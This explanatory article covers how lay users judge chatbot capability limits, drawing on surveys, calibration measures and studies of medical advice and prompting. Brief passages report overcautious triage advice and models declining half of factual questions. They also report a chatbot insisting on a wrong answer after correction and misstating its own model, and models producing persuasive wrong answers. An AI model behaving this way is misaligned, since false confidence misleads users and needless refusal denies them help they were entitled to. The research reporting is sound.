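# How accurately lay users perceive the capability limits of language model chatbots

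## What a chatbot's limits are and what counts as judging them well

A language model chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Most people who use chatbots are lay users, with no training in how developers build or test them. They still have to decide when to believe an answer and which tasks to give the chatbot. They judge its abilities by what it has done for them so far, what other people have shown them and what they have heard about its future. Researchers have run experiments on how accurate these judgments are, many using models from 2022 to 2024.

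About half of American adults can draw on their own experience when they judge chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center between 17 and 23 February 2026, and 49% said they use chatbots. Many of them have limited experience. According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of adults use one every day (8% about once, 12% several times, 4% almost constantly), and another 25% use one several times a week or less. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the overall share at about a third in 2024, but the size of the rise is uncertain because Pew changed the question. Before 2026 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and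 asked whether they had "ever used" one.

Non-users also have views on chatbots' limits. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, more than half of non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using chatbots.

### Model, product and access tier

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a large neural network that developers train to predict text. In the procedure that The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After the text "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a trained model should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely. Developers then train the model further on conversations, instructions and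 the choices of human workers who pick the best of several responses.

A chatbot is a product built around one or more language models, with an interface and often tools such as web search. The access tier, the free or paid level of the service, determines which model and tools a user gets. For instance, when OpenAI released its most advanced model in September 2026, it promised the model to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

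Users can easily mistake the limits of a chatbot product for those of a particular model. In a video that went viral in September 2026, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The chatbot answered three, spelled the word correctly, and kept answering three after Husk told it that there are four. It had also said that its underlying model was GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode runs an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. The video is therefore good evidence about the voice product in September 2026 but almost none about GPT-6. Viewers could not have learned this from the screen, and the chatbot's statement about its model was wrong.

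### Capability limits and jaggedness

A capability limit is the boundary between the tasks a system does reliably and those it does not, under stated conditions. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) locates one boundary by showing models pictures of scattered dots and finding the largest number each model counts correctly 80% of the time. That number is 3 for xAI's Grok 4.20, 7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and about 150 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Changing the conditions can shift the limit, as when GPT-5 mini drops from 7 dots to 2 with its hidden step-by-step reasoning switched off.

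The 80% standard is a choice, and a stricter one gives a different boundary. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, asks a model the same easy questions many times. According to Rojas's (2026) trade-press article, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer was enough. When only an unbroken run of correct answers counted, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed just over 92% of the easy question families. A user who asks once and gets a right answer cannot tell whether the model would pass the stricter test.

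A chatbot's limits don't follow human ideas of difficulty, which makes them harder for people to guess. Chatbots do some hard tasks well and fail some easy ones, an uneven profile of ability usually called jaggedness. GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI reports that it solves 98% of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose hardest problems are at research level. Yet *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception that includes the same model, found counting to be the weakest of the 21 abilities it measures, with scores from 4.6% to 27.5% across all the models.

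People find it easy to count, trace or match things in realistic pictures. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three participants averaged 96.1% on 85 such problems, while GPT-5.5, the best model in that comparison, scored 10.6%. Three people are a small sample, but the lowest scorer got 94.1%, so the gap hardly depends on who took part.

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put numbers on jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model's score on each task, $x_i$, with the human average $\mu_i$ and the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on the same task:

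$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Each task's score is the number of standard deviations by which the model does better or worse than people, capped at $C$ (a suggested value is 3) so that one extreme score doesn't dominate the rest. These scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. Their standard deviation is the jaggedness index, $J$, which is zero if the model is ahead of or behind people by the same amount on every task.

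In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 13.20 on AIME 2025, a competition for strong mathematics students whose human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That gives $z' = 1.99$. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scores 41% against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives $z' = -1.02$. The index for the two tasks is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has $z'$ values of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, so by this measure the newer model is stronger on both tasks and more even across them.

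Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge by calling the numbers illustrative. The example also compares the model with competition entrants on one task and ordinary adults on the other. Even with hundreds of tasks, the index would be of little use to a lay user because it measures how uneven the model's performance is but doesn't show where the weak spots are, as the profile does. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the profile that tests produce with the one that users perceive. They expect that people who see a very strong performance in one area may overestimate the system's minimum level, but they do not test this conjecture in their paper.

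### Four things to be right or wrong about

Beliefs about what a chatbot can do fall into four kinds, which studies often mix. The first and narrowest is about whether a given answer is right, which a person can settle by checking it. The second is about whether the chatbot will succeed at the next task. This is a belief about a success rate, so one trial does not settle it. The third is about how capable the chatbot is overall, which is an average across tasks and so depends on who picked them. The fourth is about where the technology is heading, which only later events can settle.

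A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Husk was right that "seventeen" has four e's and that the answer he got was wrong, but a viewer who concluded from this that OpenAI's best model was weak overall would have been mistaken.

People who know a chatbot's overall ability can likewise misjudge how it will do on a particular task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks written by experts, and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Their scores on individual tasks correlated only moderately (r = 0.42). They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. Someone who knew which model was better on average would still pick the wrong one for a fair number of tasks.

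A correct judgment of a chatbot's current limits can also be a poor guide to its future ones. In the example from Morris and colleagues, a person who called visual puzzles a weak spot of Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct, but would have been wrong to expect the weakness to last. One model generation later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the same puzzles, above the human average.

Some survey questions seem to be about capability but measure none of the four. Gottfried and colleagues found that about one in five adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot, which is confidence in themselves rather than in the chatbot. About two-thirds of adults think AI is advancing too quickly, but that is an opinion on whether the pace is welcome, and people can hold it whatever their forecast.

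### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that a user gives each answer a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The crudest check compares the two averages:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A positive bias means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, however, so a finer check groups the answers by stated confidence and looks at the mismatch within each group $k$ of $n_k$ answers:

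$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_k - \text{confidence}_k\,\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and asks how often the right one got the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

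The abbreviation stands for "area under the curve". A value of 0.5 is what guessing achieves, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, and seven are correct. Ana estimates a 90% chance that each answer is correct. Ben estimates 80% for each of the seven correct answers and 40% for each of the three wrong ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 68% |
| Answers right | 70% | 70% |
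| Bias | +20 points | −2 points |
| Calibration error | 20 points | 26 points |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Ana is overconfident by 20 points and cannot tell good answers from bad. Ben's average rating is almost exactly right, but his calibration error is larger than hers. The seven answers he rated at 80% were all right, a gap of 20 points, and the three he rated at 40% were all wrong, a gap of 40 points. His calibration error is therefore 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 points. He would appear well calibrated in a study that reported only averages, but worse calibrated than Ana in one that grouped the answers by rating.

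Ben's ratings are much more useful in practice. If he checks every answer he rates below 50%, he catches all three errors and checks nothing else. Ana's ratings give her no reason to check one answer before another. A user who rated every answer at 70% would have the same problem despite having no bias and no calibration error, so good calibration alone does not protect users from wrong answers.

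Ten answers are also a very small sample. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten will get seven or fewer right in about 7% of batches of ten, so Ana's 90% could be a sound estimate of the system's general success rate even if these ten answers fell short of it by chance. Many lay users judge from samples of about this size.

### What "overestimate" leaves open

Someone overestimates a chatbot when they believe it can do more than it can, and what it can do depends on the model, the task and the date. For example, a person who thinks that chatbots can count about twenty dots in a picture overestimates Grok 4.20 and underestimates Gemini 3.7 Flash.

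A model's limits also depend on the task. *Give the Model a Finger* puts the counting range of another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 150 dots too, though with a wide margin of error (50 to 200). But when Zhang and colleagues gave the same model fifteen problems that involved counting separate patches of land, enclosed areas in a line drawing, or connected clusters of dots, it got three right. A questionnaire that asks whether the model can count in general has no correct answer to score against, because the answer is different for dots and patches of land. Tools can also change the result. When Zhang and colleagues let coding agents write and run their own image-analysis programs, scores on the whole test rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools and settings they use to get a system to show what it can do, and most lay users do very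 little of it.

The date of a judgement about a chatbot's limits matters most for famous failures. Early in 2026 a riddle spread online: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that most models failed it. According to the tester's forum post, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 42 wrongly answered "walk", and only five were right in all of ten further runs. On 29 April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now got the riddle right and could also count the r's in "strawberry", another well-known failure. Users soon found that it still counted one r in "cranberry", which has three, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос, который был ему не под силу* (2026). The site suspected that OpenAI had only patched in the famous answers, though one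 further mistake is not enough to prove it. By then, the belief that ChatGPT would fail on "strawberry" was out of date, but it was too early to trust it to count letters in general.

Experiments need the same care. A 2023 study can establish that its participants expected too much of the model they used, but the same expectations may be accurate or even too low for the next model. How participants formed those expectations from what they saw is a fact about people, so there is less reason to think that a new model would change it.

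## Judging whether a single answer is right

Most users have only the text of a chatbot's answer to judge it by. The underlying model also computes a probability for the answer, which users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people's judgments and this probability predicted whether the answer was right.

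OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". They call these probabilities the model's confidence.

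The participants were 301 native English speakers in the United States, most without specialist knowledge of the topics. Each saw 40 questions with a model's responses and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read versions that varied in length and in how confident they sounded. The researchers also used these ratings to calculate how well people would judge the answers if the wording always matched the model's confidence.

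| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (AUC)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

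People who read the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5, while the models' own confidence scored about 0.75 or more. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Measured as a difference in calibration error, it was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, but only 2 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, people erred mainly by being overconfident.

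Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so a larger share were hard than in the original collections. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who knew the usual success rate would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored 51% on the full collection and 50% on the selected questions. The choice of questions also affects the discrimination result less, because that result doesn't depend on the average success rate, and the model's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers much better than participants did on the same questions.

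### Length and stated certainty

The second experiment used nine kinds of response, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). The typical long explanation was 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. Short ones had 24 to 34 words, and responses with no explanation had about nine.

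For all three models, people's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and over 100 for short explanations compared with none. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference.

Readers of longer explanations were more confident but no better at spotting errors. The model's chosen answer was the same at every length, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate, though it could have helped readers by exposing bad reasoning. Discrimination, or how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, moderate evidence of no difference.

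The effect of stated certainty is harder to interpret, because prompting a model to sound unsure can change its argument as well as its tone. On a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When it was then prompted to explain briefly why it was not sure, its explanation was that the carts might have different velocities, and it ended by naming another option as correct. A reader who lost confidence in the answer may have been responding to the bad argument as much as to the hesitant opening.

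### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to stated certainty, developers could make a chatbot sound sure only when the model's confidence is high. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea with a rule that uses the model's confidence $p$ and two thresholds:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

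For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. No participant used a chatbot that followed the rule. The researchers went back to the ratings from the second experiment and kept only those where the wording happened to fit the rule.

Matched wording closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. It also closed most of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and about half of it for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error fell below the model's own. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

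These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20 points and their discrimination was 0.65. Both are still better than with default explanations, so the benefit does not depend on choosing the best threshold.

Steyvers said in a UC Irvine announcement (2025) that such wording helps users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% itself, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. Matched wording did not raise participants' scores, since a person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is right. Outside the experiment,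 though, a warning could prompt a user to look the answer up.

### Checking answers to easy and hard questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users can protect themselves from a chatbot's errors by asking it only easy questions, or by checking its answers to hard ones more carefully. It covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, an open research project. The tasks were additions, anagrams, science questions, questions about the largest city within a given distance of another, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The models answered 15 phrasings of each question, giving about 4.2 million answers in total.

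The researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions were and rated each question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scores 18, and adding two numbers of 20 or more digits scores 99. They then measured how closely the models' results followed this scale, which they call difficulty concordance. Concordance is perfect if a model gets every question right up to some level of difficulty and every harder question wrong.

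They also separated wrong answers from task avoidance, meaning any response that does not answer the question, from "I don't know" to irrelevant text. Avoidance protects users from believing a false answer. In a second survey, people marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Any mismatch with the true category is a supervision error, and the dangerous kind is marking a wrong answer as correct.

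Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that people typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers as right. The rate was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing its letters with those of the proposed word, but few people know the largest city within 98 km of Altea in Spain. Participants could recognise hard questions, yet they did not reject answers more often as the difficulty rose.

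For a difficulty level to be safe, either the model must almost never be wrong there or people must catch its mistakes. The risk that a person ends up believing something false is the product of the two failures:

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted})=P(\text{wrong})\times P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})$$

If people accept 30% of wrong answers at every level of difficulty, a model that is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones will leave them with a false belief on 1.5% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones.

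Zhou and colleagues found that models failed on both easy and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. On hard questions, early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer. Models with further training on instructions and human feedback gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. When models did avoid answering, they did not do so reliably more often on harder questions.

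The conclusion that no difficulty level is safe has exceptions in the study's own data. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, and people were good at checking answers to easy sums. But a user who found chatbots safe on easy sums could not assume the same of easy geography questions.

### Do newer models admit ignorance more often?

That study tested models that are now old, and it left out those that use outside tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. These examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the faults had not disappeared but not how common they were.

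Some newer models decline to answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Declining can reduce false answers. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama declined more often and so gave false descriptions of 30%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Still, a chatbot that declines half of all questions is of limited use, especially if it could have answered many of them.

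Declining to answer helps most when a model does it selectively. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests this with questions about concepts that do not exist. Among its six main models, Gemma 3 made something up 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. However, the models that declined most on invented concepts also tended to decline more on real ones, so some of their caution was indiscriminate. The models invented an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, which implies that it exists, but went wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

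Better wording also requires a signal of when the model is likely to be wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam and separately asked them to rate each task's difficulty without solving it. The models identified the hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings barely tracked their own success. This suggests that a lay user will learn little by asking a chatbot how hard a question is. The remedy that Steyvers and colleagues proposed could still work, because it uses hidden probabilities instead of a model's statements about itself.

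Progress is clearer on easy questions, but models still get some wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that almost every leading model of the time made mistakes on almost every test of simple tasks, even after researchers removed faulty questions and checked every remaining error by hand. In the later Humanity's First Exam, even the best model failed some easy questions when it had to answer them correctly every time.

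These tests update only the first factor in the formula above, the chance that the model is wrong, because they did not have people check the answers. If people still accept 30% of wrong answers, halving a model's error rate halves the number of false beliefs, but the remaining mistakes are no easier to spot.

### Medical advice in a randomised trial

Participants in the experiments so far gained little from being right. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial based on an everyday decision about whether symptoms call for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or treatment at home. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany with no professional medical training each read one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients. They chose a level of care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a specialised symptom-checking app, and chose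 again.

Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% correct before and 54.2% after. The participants only read the advice, which the researchers had obtained by giving ChatGPT the full description, so the trial did not test how well people describe their symptoms to a chatbot or ask it follow-up questions.

Ada alone got 19 of the 27 cases right (70%), about six points more than its users did. The best available comparison for ChatGPT is a later test of the models alone, in which Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 cases, ten times each (*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*). The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. The trial's ChatGPT users scored about 20 points lower than o1-mini, but the comparison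 is loose because the cases differed and o1-mini came out after the trial.

Users can lose accuracy by abandoning a correct answer as well as by ignoring a correct suggestion. After reading ChatGPT's advice, some people who had correctly chosen home treatment changed their minds. Accuracy on cases suitable for treatment at home fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, or about ten fewer correct decisions. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 90.9% on emergencies and from 83.8% to 85.7% on cases that needed a doctor, or about eight more correct decisions in total, although neither increase was statistically significant.

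Overcautious advice is one likely cause. In the 2026 test, reasoning models such as o4-mini were better at recognising cases for home treatment, which suggests that overcaution was a weakness of earlier versions. Alarming advice is another likely cause. In interviews that accompanied the trial, one person had felt sure the symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. The trial's figures on how many people ignored correct advice are inconsistent, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from people ignoring it.

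People didn't simply follow ChatGPT's advice; after reading it, 83% of the German participants kept their original decision. In the multiple-choice experiments, by contrast, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. The difference may have to do with what people knew beforehand. The German participants had made a decision before they saw any advice, and many people have some experience of illness. Those answering the exam questions saw the model's answer first and estimated that they would have got fewer than half of such questions right themselves.

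### Missing knowledge or persuasive text

People may accept wrong answers mainly because they lack the knowledge to check them or because they take fluent text as a sign of competence, as they might with a person who speaks well on a subject.

Several results support the first explanation. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that people caught errors best in sums and anagrams, which they could check themselves. Fluent wording around a wrong anagram doesn't matter much if the reader can compare the letters.

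Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it lower. This seems to count against the idea that knowing a topic helps people judge answers about it. However, self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, and few of these people were likely to be experts.

Medical students, unlike lay users, have some training in diagnosis. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct among students with a language model and 32.4% among those without one. This suggests that people with some training can make good use of a model's suggestions, but it does not show that they can catch its errors. In one case, 85.3% of students with the model found the diagnosis and none of those without it did. If the model was right in that case, students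 who accepted its answer without checking would have done just as well.

The length experiment is the best evidence for the second explanation. People were more confident when they read a long explanation than when they read a short one, although they were no less knowledgeable. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. These studies varied the amount of text and the certainty it expressed, but they did not compare fluent explanations with clumsy ones, so the effect of fluency itself remains an inference.

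The two explanations are compatible, because people who can't check an answer have only its length, tone and stated certainty to judge it by. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may make these cues misleading. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so models trained on their choices may learn to write convincingly even when the models' own confidence is low.

People can judge a chatbot's answer better when they have more than the answer itself to go on. In the experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on incorrect responses when the chatbot provided sources. Some people in the German interviews valued Ada's estimates of how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms have a given condition, and missed such numbers in ChatGPT's advice. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that user supervision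 is not the solution, which is fair when people have only the answer to look at.

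## What a few exchanges reveal about tasks not yet tried

People often decide which other tasks to give a chatbot after a short session. A short session limits what anyone can conclude about those tasks, even someone who judges every answer perfectly and makes no errors of reasoning.

### What ten right answers rule out

Suppose that a chatbot fails a fraction $q$ of all tasks of some kind, and a user tries $n$ of them at random. The chance that it gets all $n$ right is $(1-q)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, a statistician looks for the $q$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

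$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a chatbot gets ten out of ten tasks right, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 26%, so it could fail one task in four.

| Right answers in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures are upper bounds, not best guesses. Someone who initially thought every success rate equally likely would, after ten successes, put the chance of success on the next task at 11 in 12. But ten successes are weak evidence against a fairly high failure rate, because a chatbot that fails one task in ten will complete ten tasks without an error 35% of the time.

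The bound also covers only tasks like those the user tried. Ten right answers about European history put no limit on how often the chatbot might fail at arithmetic. If 80% of a user's future tasks resemble the ones in the session and 20% are of a new kind, the highest plausible failure rate across all of them is 41%, because the chatbot might fail every task of the new kind. This is a practical problem because chatbots' abilities are jagged, so one that does well on hard tasks may still fail easy ones.

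A perfect reasoner could use more of the evidence from one task to judge another if she knew which tasks depend on the same abilities in the chatbot. She can't learn that from the formula or the session.

### How much a success or a failure proves

The bound attributes every failure to the chatbot, but a failure can also come from how the user worded the request, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot lacks the ability. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a model often fails a task and then succeeds when the user rewords the request. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt made some models of the time succeed at whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that they otherwise failed.

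*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on language models as research tools in the social sciences, draws the same distinction. One success is enough to show a potential capacity, but one failure does not rule it out. The researcher may have picked too weak a model or written a poor prompt, or the model's safety training may have led it to refuse. Chance matters too, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same request.

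A success doesn't always show that a model can do a task reliably. Bowman notes that the model may have memorised an example or a method from its training data without learning a robust way to do the task. The risk is greater when someone else chose the example to impress.

How much evidence a success or failure provides also depends on how easily a system without the ability could succeed by luck. In one invented example, the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests. With an ordinary user's prompts, a system with the ability succeeds 60% of the time, and a system without it succeeds 1% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by 60, while a failure divides them by about 2.5. In a second invented example, the task is a four-option question, which a system with the ability gets right 95% of the time and a guesser 25% of the time. A success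 then multiplies the odds by 3.8, while a failure divides them by 15.

The usual advice to discount failures suits open-ended tasks that depend heavily on the prompt, but it is much less suited to multiple-choice questions. It also concerns only what a system can do at its best. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will work reliably with their own prompts should count failures with those prompts.

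Bowman considers positive results on well-designed tests much more reliable than negative ones, but he accepts that careful researchers had found what looked like systematic weaknesses in the models of early 2023, including in how they handled negation.

### Prompting without training

Lay users are especially likely to see failures that better prompting would have prevented. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a well-known early study, looked at people without AI expertise who tried to design prompts for a chatbot. The participants did not test how the chatbot behaved across a range of situations. The models of early 2023 are out of date, but testing too few situations is a human habit. It leaves the designer, like a user who has seen ten right answers, not knowing how the chatbot will handle tasks not yet tried.

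Some users don't realise that their wording matters. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an assistant for help with software. One thought it worked the same way as a search engine. Another typed keywords taken from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. The assistant offered guidelines for writing prompts, but only five people used them, and others said it was faster to keep adjusting their own prompts.

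A user can know that an answer is wrong without knowing how to get a better one. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, asked 120 beginning programmers at three institutions to write prompts for code and edit them when the code was wrong. A program checked the code, so the students did not have to spot the errors themselves. They still struggled, even with problems at their own level.

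*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, 2026) reports that a 45-minute lesson probably made people with no background in computer science a little better at specifying what they wanted a program to compute. The skill may take more practice than one lesson allows.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, measured how much the conversation itself can reduce performance. It gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action. Some participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants described the symptoms themselves, unlike in the German trial of ChatGPT's advice.

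| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The models named a relevant condition less often, by 18 to 32 percentage points, when participants relayed the scenario than when the models received it directly. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition even less often, in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than the chatbot users.

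Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The model named a relevant condition almost every time it was given the full scenario, so a participant who never saw the right condition in the conversation would usually be wrong to conclude that the model knew too little medicine. They would have had some reason, though, to conclude that the chatbot would be of little help to them. Developers have since replaced the models used in the trial, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions. People may still leave out the symptom that matters, because recognising it takes medical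 knowledge.

### Ten answers to the same question

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because the program picks each word at random, weighted by probabilities that the model computes. Small changes in wording add to the variation. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from a single conversation how much the advice varied.

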